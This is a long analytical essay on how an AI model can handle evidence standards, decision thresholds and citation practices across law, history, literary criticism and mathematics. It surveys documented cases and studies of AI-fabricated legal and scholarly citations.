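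Toulmin's layout suggests how to deal with the astrologer. Suppose he says that a colleague is probably jealous because she was born in early November. His warrant is that people born then tend to be jealous. That is a claim about temperament, so its backing has to be evidence about birthdays and temperaments, but he has only a tradition. The subject of the claim, not the profession of the person making it, determines what backing it needs.

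Toulmin's fields don't line up neatly with university departments. He put two arguments in the same field when their data and conclusions were of the same logical type, so a single legal opinion may span several fields, with arguments about statutes, chemistry and somebody's motives. Martínez García argues that Toulmin used "field" to draw attention to the need for local criteria, and never meant it as a technical tool for analysing arguments. Toulmin therefore doesn't give developers a list of disciplines with a standard for each.

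Better evidence for variation comes from people who have watched researchers at work. The sociologist Knorr Cetina, in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), compared high energy physics with molecular biology, two sciences that an outsider might expect to share a method. Her paper on the same comparison, *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, describes physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, searching for a particle called the top quark in the late 1980s. One experiment expected about 40 top quark events among six million candidates that had passed a first selection. In many sciences a careful measurement is evidence by itself, but these physicists held that purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves". They had to combine a measurement with theory and a simulation of their detector before it counted as a result. They also spent more time designing, building and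 understanding the detector than on the data.

Molecular biologists, by her account, tend to respond to a failed procedure by varying it until something works, often without finding out what went wrong. A physicist who treated a detector that way would not know what its readings meant. If two natural sciences differ this much, an instruction to "follow scientific practice" would be too vague to guide an assistant.

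However, Knorr Cetina was describing how people work, and people can work very differently while holding evidence to the same test. When physicists at CERN searched for the top quark and didn't find it, they used a simulation to calculate how often their detector would have caught one of a given mass, and reported that it was unlikely to exist below a certain mass. They were right not to rule it out entirely, because physicists in the United States found it in 1995 at a much higher mass. A historian reading a chronicle that doesn't mention a murder also asks whether she would expect to see it there if it had happened, but she answers from what she knows about the chronicler.

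### The case for unity

In *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush* (2001), Susan Haack, a philosopher at the University of Miami, argues that people in every empirical field use evidence in the same way. Physicists, detectives and historians all make an informed guess, test it against the evidence, and then keep, change or drop it. Scientists have better instruments, more mathematics and more colleagues checking their work, but she holds that the standards of strong evidence are the same for everyone.

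Haack compares evidence to a crossword in which the clues are our experience and the crossing entries are our other beliefs. In *Clues to the Puzzle of Scientific Evidence* (2001), she sets out what makes an entry reasonable: how well it fits the clue and the crossing entries, how secure those crossing entries are independently of the entry itself, and how much of the crossword is complete. The second criterion covers the historian's rule about independent sources.

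Haack (1995) explains many apparent clashes of standards as disagreements about facts. Suppose two members of a hiring committee argue over whether a candidate's handwriting counts against him. One believes that handwriting reveals character and the other thinks this is nonsense. Haack points out that they differ only in their background beliefs, though they seem to have different standards of evidence. If handwriting doesn't reveal character, the candidate's handwriting is irrelevant, whatever anyone on the committee thinks.

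She tests this view in most detail on a lawsuit. Robert Joiner repaired electrical transformers for a city in Georgia, often with his hands and arms in the fluid that cooled them. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the fluid contained PCBs, chemicals so hazardous that Congress had banned their production. In 1991, when he was 37, doctors told him that he had lung cancer. He had smoked for about eight years and had a family history of the disease, but he sued Monsanto, General Electric and Westinghouse, arguing that the chemicals had brought the cancer on many years early. His experts relied on several kinds of study, including experiments on mice. General Electric's lawyers replied that weak pieces of evidence are still weak when combined. In 1997 the US Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge was entitled to exclude the experts' testimony.

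Haack argues that the lawyers' reply confused two ways evidence can be weak. A study may be unreliable, and adding more unreliable studies doesn't help much. Or a study may be sound but show too little by itself, and several such studies can be strong evidence together. For example, neither Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs nor Erwin Chargaff's discovery that some of DNA's components occur in roughly equal amounts established its structure alone. Together with a few other results, they left the double helix as the only structure that fitted. Haack complains that neither side in Joiner's case seriously asked whether his evidence interlocked in the same way.

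The case also shows why an assistant can't let its conclusions vary with the user's discipline. The mouse experiments bear on Joiner's cancer only if mice are enough like people in the relevant ways. Toxicologists and epidemiologists may be used to giving such experiments different weight, but how alike mice and people are doesn't depend on who is asking. If an assistant used the same studies to tell a toxicologist that the chemicals probably caused the cancer and an epidemiologist that they probably didn't, it would mislead at least one of them.

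Applying the common standard still requires knowledge of the field. Haack compares an outsider judging scientific evidence to an average American judging a crossword whose answers are all in Turkish. A judge has to know about the lungs of mice to decide whether the mouse studies matter. In an interview with Mozartcultures, Haack also says that different ways of inquiring suit physical, historical and mathematical questions. She argues that the same things make evidence good in every field, which is compatible with all the variety of method that Knorr Cetina found.

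A developer might try to avoid these difficulties by having the assistant accept whatever people in the relevant field accept. American courts have tried something similar. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court excluded the result of an early lie detector test offered by a murder defendant, holding that a new technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field to which it belongs". But the court didn't say how widely to draw the field, and as Haack observes, the test gets easier to pass as the field gets narrower. Graphology, for example, would pass if only graphologists counted. In 1958 another court admitted a test for drug use that most doctors didn't know about, because the specialists who might be expected to use it accepted it.

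Researchers in a large and respectable field can also get used to weak evidence. In 2015 a group of psychologists reported repeating 100 published studies. Nearly all the originals had found statistically significant effects, but only 36% of the repeats did. An assistant that copied psychologists' habits in 2010 would have confidently asserted many findings that later failed to replicate. Haack treats general acceptance as a rough and rather conservative guide to what is well supported, and this seems right. An assistant should usually believe what the textbooks say, because it is usually true, but it also needs to be able to notice when a field's methods have a poor record.

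Some differences between fields reflect more than the quality of evidence. For example, the hearsay rule would probably keep More's report of Tyrell's confession from a jury. Courts have aims besides finding the truth, such as fairness to the accused and an end to the dispute. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* goes further, arguing that, with some qualifications, the theory of knowledge isn't directly relevant to how a legal system should design its evidence rules. An assistant can tell a lawyer that the report is inadmissible and a historian that it is late and second-hand, while making the same estimate of how likely the confession is to be real.

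Haack's account fits mathematics and literary criticism less well. She contrasts the crossword with a mathematical proof, so she doesn't mean a good fit with the clues to replace a proof. Pólya's conjecture fitted every case anyone had checked, but it was false. The crossword is a good model of how details support a reading in criticism, but a crossword normally has one solution. On election day in 1996 *The New York Times* printed one in which an answer could be either CLINTON or BOBDOLE, because every crossing clue worked both ways. "Black Halloween animal", for example, could be CAT or BAT. Many critics think Henry James built "The Turn of the Screw" to support two readings in the same way, so a critic can judge each detail by the ordinary standards and still have two complete readings.

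### The case for stakes

Toulmin and Haack were mainly concerned with what makes support good. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner made a strong argument that how much support is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake and not on the field. He argued that no amount of evidence completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that a more serious mistake calls for stronger evidence. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison, but would settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, even though both examples come from industrial quality control and the statistics could be identical.

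Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel introduced in the 1960s. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) showed that the same problem arises long before a scientist reaches a conclusion. Toxicologists testing whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals have to choose a level of statistical significance, which sets how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as a real effect. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Douglas notes that researchers usually take the level from the tradition of their area or from their statistics package. Such a convention may work reasonably well, but it balances harm to the public against harm to industry without anyone having considered either.

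Hempel and Douglas limit the role of values. The harm a mistake could do can affect how much evidence we ask for, but it can't count as evidence. If the employee badly needs to change jobs, that is a good reason to check her clause carefully, but no reason to think the clause is void.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. This policy is attractive for an AI assistant, which could attach "95%" to an answer and let the user decide. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% is still accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 95%. Many philosophers found this unconvincing. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's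 critics had a point but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly on practical grounds.

An assistant also needs a threshold for practical reasons. A full answer about the princes might contain thirty claims, and few readers could use thirty percentages, so the assistant has to state some claims flatly and qualify or omit others. But when one claim matters far more than the rest, Jeffrey's policy is a good one. The employee knows better than the assistant how much a mistake about her clause would hurt her, and "about 80% likely to be enforceable" lets her use that knowledge.

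### Working out the threshold

The argument about stakes can be made exact with a simple scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and abstention earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, an assistant that asserts it earns on average:

p − (1 − p)c

Assertion beats abstention when this is greater than 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + c) > c, so the assistant should assert the answer only when:

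p > c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (c = 1), the threshold is 50%. At c = 9 it is 90%, and at c = 50 it is about 98%. The earlier calculation for criminal trials has the same form, and benchmarks that deduct marks for wrong answers use the same arithmetic.

Assistants can often do something better than either asserting or abstaining, which is to check. Let k now stand for the cost of a check, in time, money or the user's patience, and suppose for the moment that the check always reveals whether the answer is right. If it is right, the assistant asserts it and earns 1. If it is wrong, the assistant abstains and earns 0. On average checking earns p − k. It therefore beats flat assertion when p − k > p − (1 − p)c, which simplifies to:

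k < (1 − p)c

The right-hand side is the average loss from the mistakes that a check would prevent. Checking must also be better than abstaining, which it is whenever k is less than p.

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the employee's clause is unenforceable, and that we put the burden of looking up the current law at 0.1. A law student who wants to mention the clause in a seminar loses little if the answer is wrong, so we can set c at 1. The employee may resign because of the answer and then be sued, so we can set c at 50 for her. These numbers are only illustrative.

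| | Assert | Check first | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law student (c = 1) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Employee (c = 50) | −1.55 | 0.85 | 0 |

The assistant should answer the student outright. For the employee, checking is much better than answering outright or staying silent, and answering outright is the worst of the three because 95% is below her threshold of 98%. With these values of p and k, checking is the best choice when c is greater than 2. High stakes are therefore mainly a reason to look things up, and an assistant that only became more evasive would lose most of the benefit.

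The main objection to giving each discipline its own threshold is that stakes can easily vary more within a field than between fields. The student and the employee asked the same legal question with the same evidence, but the employee had more at stake. Similarly, a lemma hardly matters in a homework exercise, but the same lemma might support a proof that the software in an insulin pump is safe. A discipline can still supply a default when the assistant knows nothing about the user's purpose, because a wrong answer about the law probably does more harm on average than a wrong answer about a novella. Once the employee mentions that she is resigning on Friday, the assistant has much better information and should drop the default.

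Discipline still affects the calculation because the available checks differ by discipline. If a check catches only a share s of the wrong answers, it is worth doing when k < s(1 − p)c. For the employee, a check that catches 80% of mistakes would be worth up to 2 points, or twenty times the lookup's k. For a Lean proof of the right statement, s is close to 1. It is lower for a legal database, which can't show that the assistant has misapplied a sound ruling, and close to 0 for a claim about what happened to the princes. When s is that low, higher stakes would leave the assistant to choose between qualifying the claim and abstaining.

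An assistant can also do harm by saying nothing, just as Douglas's toxicologists do harm if they miss a real danger. If the penalty for abstaining is a points, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c). Suppose the employee has to accept or reject a new job tonight and can't reach a lawyer. With c at 50 and a at 10, the assistant should give its best answer if it is more than about 78% sure, even if it can't check that answer.

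Haack would object to p. In *The Embedded Epistemologist* (2012), she argues that degrees of proof in court aren't mathematical probabilities. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, but when there is hardly any evidence, neither may have any real support. This is a fair objection to putting a precise number on Richard's guilt. In other cases, such as lemmas, p can more modestly mean how often the assistant is right when it gives answers of this kind. For the princes, the formula can still show which considerations favour caution, but we shouldn't expect an exact threshold from it.

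### What the evidence licenses and how a field words it

An assistant could hold one view of the evidence and still write like a lawyer for lawyers and like a critic for critics. In *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, Rudkin (2026), a social statistician at the University of Manchester, separates what a paper claims from how it is worded. Rudkin's method is for revising academic papers, whether the reviser is a person or an AI system. Under this method, the evidence and the author's judgement limit what a paper may claim. The discipline, the type of paper and the journal shape the wording but can't change that limit.

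Rudkin's main example is an imaginary study of a social programme. People who had contact with the programme were less likely to drop out of some activity later, but they weren't randomly assigned to it. The author can write that contact "was associated with" less dropping out, but not that it "reduced" dropping out. An editor can't insist on "reduced" because it is a more vigorous verb, or shorten the paper by cutting the sentence that explains that assignment wasn't random, because readers need that sentence to interpret the result. Rudkin adds that inserting "may" wouldn't repair an unsupported causal claim, because the study would still lack the evidence for it. He always ranks verified evidence first among the considerations and house style last.

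This answers part of the worry about bad habits. If researchers in some field routinely write "reduced" when they have only found an association, an assistant can use their terminology and format without copying that verb. It also gives a clear rule for the mathematician, who may write "clearly" to colleagues but may not call a conjecture a theorem. Rudkin presents the scheme as a design and hasn't tested whether it improves anyone's writing. The scheme also doesn't specify where the limit lies in a particular case. To find it, an author still needs to know what counts as support for the claim, the question Toulmin and Haack addressed.

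The distinction is harder to apply when different readers understand the same words as different claims. Disciplines differ in how often their writers hedge, and critics often state an interpretation as plain fact, as in "The governess hallucinates the ghosts." Other critics understand this as a reading the writer is prepared to defend, but a student who has just finished the novella may think she missed a fact about the plot. Rudkin recognises that a small qualifier can be part of a claim, so the test has to include how the reader will understand the sentence. An assistant can leave the sentence as it is for the critic but should add "on Edmund Wilson's reading" for the student.

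## Citations: what each field requires and what false ones do

A citation lets readers find the support for a claim, and fields use citations for different purposes. In law, the cited ruling is often what makes the claim true. If the employee's lawyer writes that a noncompete clause becomes enforceable once the employer keeps its promise, she cites "*Alex Sheshunoff Management Services v. Johnson*, 209 S.W.3d 644 (Tex. 2006)". The numbers refer to volume 209, page 644 of the *South Western Reporter*, third series, and the brackets give the court and the year. Another lawyer can tell from this line alone that the ruling comes from the Texas Supreme Court and how much authority it carries.

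A historian's footnote to an unpublished document names the archive, the collection and the page, so that another historian can read the same sheet. She may need to, because a lot can change between a document and a quotation from it. The 1936 English translation of Dominic Mancini's account of 1483 is titled "The Usurpation of Richard the Third", but Mancini's Latin title has the word *occupatione*, which can simply mean taking possession. Anyone who wants to argue from the title that Mancini thought Richard had no right to the throne should look at the Latin first.

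Literary critics need the exact words and the edition they come from. In 1941 the American critic F. O. Matthiessen praised a passage in Herman Melville's novel *White-Jacket* in which a sailor sinking into the sea feels a "soiled fish" brush past him. Matthiessen thought hardly anyone but Melville could have come up with the phrase. But Melville had written "coiled", and the printer of a later edition got the letter wrong. Another scholar compared the editions and pointed this out in 1949.

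Mathematicians cite partly to give credit. Crediting a theorem to the wrong person is unfair, but it doesn't make the theorem false. They also cite results to avoid proving them again, and a mistake in that kind of citation can invalidate the whole proof. For example, a well-known theorem guarantees that a continuous function on an interval reaches a largest value, provided that the interval includes both its endpoints. On the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the function f(x) = x gets as close to 1 as you like but never reaches a largest value. A student who cites the theorem and forgets the condition can "prove" something false even though the source is correct.

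### How densely each field cites

In 1999 the linguist Ken Hyland published a count of the citations in 80 research articles, ten from each of eight disciplines. Macmillan's *Differences across Disciplines* reproduces his tables, from which these figures come:

| Discipline | Citations per paper | Citations per 1,000 words | Share that quote directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 104.0 | 12.5 | 13% |
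| Marketing | 94.9 | 10.1 | 5% |
| Philosophy | 85.2 | 10.8 | 3% |
| Biology | 82.7 | 15.5 | 0% |
| Applied linguistics | 75.3 | 10.8 | 10% |
| Electronic engineering | 42.8 | 8.4 | 0% |
| Mechanical engineering | 27.5 | 7.3 | 0% |
| Physics | 24.8 | 7.4 | 0% |

None of our four fields is in the table, so a developer can't use it to decide how densely an assistant should cite in a legal or historical answer. The biologists cited more densely than anyone else in it, which rules out the guess that scientists cite lightly and everyone else cites heavily. The philosophers worked the cited author into the sentence about 65% of the time, compared with about 10% for the biologists.

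Physicists cited about 40% less often per word than sociologists, probably because they share a lot of background knowledge that they don't need to cite to each other, and not because their claims had less support. An assistant's readers may have none of that knowledge, so if it cites as sparsely as a physicist, they could have nothing to check.

Citation habits also change quickly. Hyland and Jiang (2017), in *Points of Reference*, counted citations in 360 articles from the same journals in 1965, 1985 and 2015. Across applied linguistics, sociology, biology and electrical engineering, the rate roughly doubled, from 68.1 to 137.8 per 10,000 words. In applied linguistics it rose by over 270%. Hyland and Jiang suggest, as plausible interpretations, that there is more research to cite, that it is easier to find online, and that authors now have to work harder to show how their research fits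 into the field. An instruction to "cite as sociologists do" would have meant something quite different in 1965, but the lower citation rate then doesn't mean that the evidence in sociology was proportionally worse.

### Four ways a citation can fail

Citations went wrong long before AI. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Nature that citations already contained many inaccuracies before chatbots, and that wholly invented references are a different problem. Four failures are worth separating because each needs its own check:

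| Failure | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A Texas ruling that no court ever issued | Look up the source in a catalogue or database |
| Misattribution | Mancini, cited as saying that Richard had the princes killed | Read the cited passage and compare it with the claim |
| Altered quotation | "Soiled fish" for "coiled fish" | Compare the words with the source, in the right edition |
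| A real source that no longer holds | The 1994 ruling in *Light v. Centel Cellular*, cited as current Texas law | Look for later rulings, corrections or retractions |

Software can do the first check quickly. Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, offers a free tool that matches legal citations against more than 18 million in its records. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, stresses that a match confirms only that the case exists. Somebody still has to read the case carefully to find out whether it supports the point.

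Searching for a case by name can mislead, because a judge who condemns a fake case names it in a real decision, which the search will find. The legal database Lexis puts a notice on such decisions, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new version, which warns of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". Fake academic references spread in a similar way. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that other papers cited but that they couldn't link to any real publication. A lookup should therefore end at the text of the ruling or article rather than at a mention of it elsewhere.

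Software can also catch many altered quotations by searching the source for the exact words. But fixing a quotation can leave a false claim in place. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, whose court filing contained quotations that didn't exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, which turned an altered quotation into a misattribution. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

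Lawyers have the best system for spotting real sources that are no longer reliable. A citator shows them whether later courts have overturned or weakened a ruling. Journals publish retractions, but historians have nothing comparable for most of their evidence. In 1933, for example, two experts examined bones that workmen had found at the Tower of London in 1674, and concluded that they were probably those of Edward V and his brother. Later specialists pointed out that the examination hadn't established the children's sex or when they died. The report is real and people usually describe it correctly, but it is much weaker evidence than it once seemed. An assistant could learn this only by reading what others have since written about the bones.

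### False citations in court

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six rulings that did not exist. When the court and the other side asked about them, the lawyers stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case shows why a model's assurance that its own citation is real is very weak evidence. It also shows that different failures can occur together. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten pieces of fabricated case law in *Mata*, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

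Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started this database in 2025 because he found little data on how often such cases occurred. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

Charlotin counts a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. An opponent's allegation isn't normally enough. His database therefore misses fakes that nobody noticed and those the parties dealt with before a judge wrote anything. Its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easiest to get. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it doesn't count the filings whose citations were all sound.

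Social Science Space describes an analysis of his data up to December 2025, in which fabricated citations were the most common type of error. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Fabricated citations may lead partly because courts can catch them more easily. A judge's clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument.

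The pace of new cases has recently slowed. Fortune (2026) reported that they came up two or three times a month before Charlotin began logging them, and about five times a day by May 2026. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by 23 November, or about two a day. The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions, but three successive falls are unlikely to be chance. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which fits the finding above that the newest models hardly ever make up sources.

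He has concluded that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Matthew Lee, an English barrister who keeps a British tracker, disagrees. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) recalls expecting better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but says it is still significant. About 64% of his first 100 entries concern people without a lawyer and 18% concern lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. His tracker includes suspected and disputed cases, so it isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's database.

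Charlotin is probably right about the frequency, since American state courts alone receive tens of millions of cases a year. But a rare mistake can do a lot of damage. In one High Court dispute over $21 million between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales Court Cases* (2026) describes this and other cases that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found in the year's published judgments.

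State prosecutors have made the same mistake. In April 2026 a senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did at age 11. Her written reasons referred three times to a nonexistent 2024 ruling, *R v J*. She later said she had meant a real 2009 decision, *R v JTB*, but the boy's lawyers replied that her legal propositions weren't in that decision either. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but were firm that the mistake made no difference to the outcome. Some of the propositions were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others.

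A false citation can do harm even when the legal proposition it supports is correct. The boy's lawyers couldn't know the propositions were correct until they had searched for *R v J*, failed to find it, and checked them against another case. They received the written reasons only in October, so for more than five months nobody outside the prosecution service could have noticed the mistake. The false reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to the *Guardian* report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). If so, the prosecutor may not have set out to use AI.

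Giving a model access to real legal documents reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran the first preregistered test of legal research tools that retrieve documents and write answers from them. They put more than 200 legal questions to three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which the companies had advertised as largely free of hallucination. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support. By this definition, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI, the most accurate, answered 65% of the questions correctly, and Westlaw's research tool answered 42% correctly.

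These figures describe products that are long out of date, but the explanation for the mistakes still applies. A retrieval system mostly looks for text that resembles the question, and an overruled decision resembles it just as much as a valid one. Lexis+ AI, for example, applied the abortion law test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The employee in Texas could easily meet the same problem, because *Light v. Centel Cellular* discusses her kind of clause and would come up in almost any search.

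Newer tests suggest the mistakes have become harder to see. Hicks reports that when the legal AI company Harvey recently tested AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. They also dropped strong arguments from earlier filings and conceded points for no good reason. The cases cited in such a brief are real, so checking that they exist would not reveal these mistakes.

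### Requests for records that don't exist

In history, librarians and archivists deal with many of the false citations. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives historians use heavily, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents, and even platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports that users have gone looking for a "Journal of International Relief" and an "International Humanitarian Digital Repository", neither of which exists.

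Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that her library estimates that about 15% of the reference questions it receives by email now come from ChatGPT. Only some of these questions contain made-up references, but each of those can take a lot of work. If someone asks for a book that doesn't exist, a librarian can search a few large catalogues and be fairly sure it doesn't. But a letter might exist in only one copy, in a box that nobody has catalogued, so "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist", Falls said. Her library plans to ask people to check their sources first and disclose which came from AI, and it will probably limit the time its staff spend on verification.

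According to Gizmodo, Falls has found that users often doubt librarians who tell them a record doesn't exist. The Red Cross felt the need to add that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information. Besides wasting time, a fabricated archival reference can therefore reinforce the suspicions of someone who already believes there is a cover-up. That person can treat the failed search as evidence, much as a historian treats a gap in the record, but without any reason to think the document ever existed.

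The Red Cross goes too far when it tells readers that chatbots always produce an answer and can't indicate that no information exists. In the OpenAI comparison described earlier, one model declined to answer about half of a set of factual questions, so an assistant can learn to say that it knows of no such document. The warning is fair for the older chatbots that sent people looking for journals that don't exist.

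### Literary studies and mathematics

Nobody seems to keep a record of invented quotations in literary criticism comparable to Charlotin's database, and documented cases are scarce. The nearest well-documented case is a book about AI. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes discovering AI-invented quotations in his own book. The book had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but 26 of its quotations still didn't hold up. Editing doesn't catch a false quotation unless somebody opens the source. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported that the *New York Times* had found several of them in May.

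The lack of recorded cases in literary criticism is weak evidence that the problem is rare there. Courts publish decisions about false citations, but no one publishes a record of misquotations in student essays. The errors may also be small and hard to notice. John Silver's argument about "The Turn of the Screw" depends on the governess's words "I made sure". If an assistant wrote "I was sure" from memory, the sentence would still sound like Henry James, but the evidence that she had asked somebody about the strange man would be lost.

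Mathematics has better documentation, much of it from research-level tests in 2026. In a set of tests called First Proof, mathematicians gave leading models ten questions from their own unpublished research. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) reviews the mathematicians' comments on the answers. On a topology question, several attempts attributed nonexistent lemmas to a work by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and in at least one the model seems to have invented a whole paper and relied on its results.

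Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then ran a small audit. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model, write eight proofs for three of the questions. An automatic check matched 16 of the 22 citations to real papers, couldn't settle the other six, and confirmed none as fake. But none of the proofs was correct, and each relied on an important claim it didn't justify. One proof treated two probability distributions as equivalent, called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and cited nothing. The claim was false, and it was the main point the question tested.

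A citation checker can't catch this mistake, because there is no citation to check. It also couldn't catch another mistake in the audit, where the model applied a real theorem to a case the theorem doesn't cover. Eight proofs by one old model can't show how common either mistake is today, but they do show that a missing citation can matter as much as a false one in mathematics, where "it is well known that" may replace the hardest step.

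Stronger models have had similar trouble. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) observed in *QED* that a "high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 contained some error, though they don't give a figure. The models made up theorem statements, credited results to the wrong sources and cited papers that didn't contain the result. QED, the team's system for writing proofs, therefore checks every borrowed result against the exact statement in its source. In one test, the system's checks accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts agreed with all 17. QED also checks the logic of each step, so this agreement can't be attributed to the citation check alone.

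Published scholarship contains invented references too. Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match a database because of a typing error or an obscure source, so the team estimated how much the unmatched share had risen since before people began using language models. By August 2025 it had risen by 0.39 percentage points on arXiv, where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post their papers, and by 1.91 points on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. These figures don't separate out any of our four fields, and the matching works less well on heavily mathematical papers.

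Peer review caught few of the invented references. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of those references were still there. They consider invented titles the easiest form of the problem to detect, and think that real references that don't support the claim are more common. Their data predate the latest models, so the rates may have changed.

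### What chatbots cite when they search

An assistant with a search tool can usually avoid inventing sources, but it can still pick the wrong kind. A 2025 study (abstract reproduced in Library Learning Space, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Perplexity on 30 questions from law, health sciences and library science. The health questions produced more scholarly sources, while the law questions were more likely to produce blogs and professional websites. The chatbots rarely retrieved case law, systematic reviews (studies that combine all the research on a question) or anything behind a paywall.

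The study is small, and the chatbots have changed a great deal since. But the pattern in law might persist, because law firms publish thousands of free articles about noncompete clauses, written for people like the employee, and these are easier to find and read than a judgment. The articles are often accurate, but they aren't legal authority and may be out of date, like those about the failed federal ban. An assistant can use an article to find the ruling and perhaps to explain it, but it should cite the ruling for what the law is. This is now easier because Free Law Project lets people connect several popular assistants directly to its court records.

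### A minimum rule for each field

In every field, an assistant should cite a source as support only if it has read the passage it relies on. If it remembers a source but can't look it up, it can suggest the source as something to search for and say that it hasn't checked it. It should then leave out page numbers and catalogue numbers, because a model is likely to get such arbitrary details wrong.

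This rule doesn't require an assistant to cite more. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 citations from 10 models against three scholarly databases and found that no model produced citations unless the prompt asked for them. If an assistant without a search tool had to support every sentence with a source, it would be under constant pressure to make one up. It should be free to answer without a reference and say so.

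Connecting the assistant to a database isn't enough to meet the rule either. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model can still corrupt a reference while processing the search results. A simple precaution is to have ordinary software copy the reference from the database record into the answer, so the model never has to retype it.

The failures in court justify the strictest version of the rule. For each case it cites, an assistant should confirm that the case exists, the cited passage supports the point, the ruling carries authority where the user lives, and no later court or legislature has undone it. Without a citator, it should say that it hasn't confirmed whether the ruling is still good law. The employee can then ask a lawyer that one question, which is much cheaper than asking about everything.

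For history, the assistant should cite what it has seen. If it knows Thomas More's words only from a modern biography, it should cite the biography and say that the biography quotes More. It should copy an archive's catalogue number from the catalogue or leave it out. When a search finds nothing, it should tell the user where it looked, without concluding that the record doesn't exist or that somebody is hiding it.

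In literary studies, the assistant should put quotation marks only around words copied from a text it can see, and it should name the edition if the wording matters. Without the text, it can paraphrase and say that it is doing so. The paraphrase must still be accurate, as the case of the lawyer who deleted his quotation marks shows. If a claim depends on two or three words, as Silver's does, the assistant should get the text before it answers.

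In mathematics, the assistant should state a borrowed result in full, with all its conditions, say where the reader can find it, and explain why the conditions hold in this case. It should do the same when it writes "by a standard result", unless the reader certainly knows the result. Alternatively, it can prove the result. If the proof is in Lean, any theorem it takes from Mathlib already has a checked proof, and the code won't compile if a condition is missing. The student's lemma could then be trusted without any references, though whoever first proved the borrowed theorem would still deserve credit.

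## Hedging: how confidence is worded in each field

A hedge can express doubt, or it can be a courtesy to a colleague. Suppose a historian writes that the bones from the Tower of London "may be" those of Edward V and his brother. She hedges because she doesn't know whose they are. Suppose she then writes in a book review that the author "may have overlooked" the Latin title of Mancini's account. She has read the book, which quotes only the English translation, and has no doubt about the mistake. She hedges here so that her colleague can admit it without losing face.

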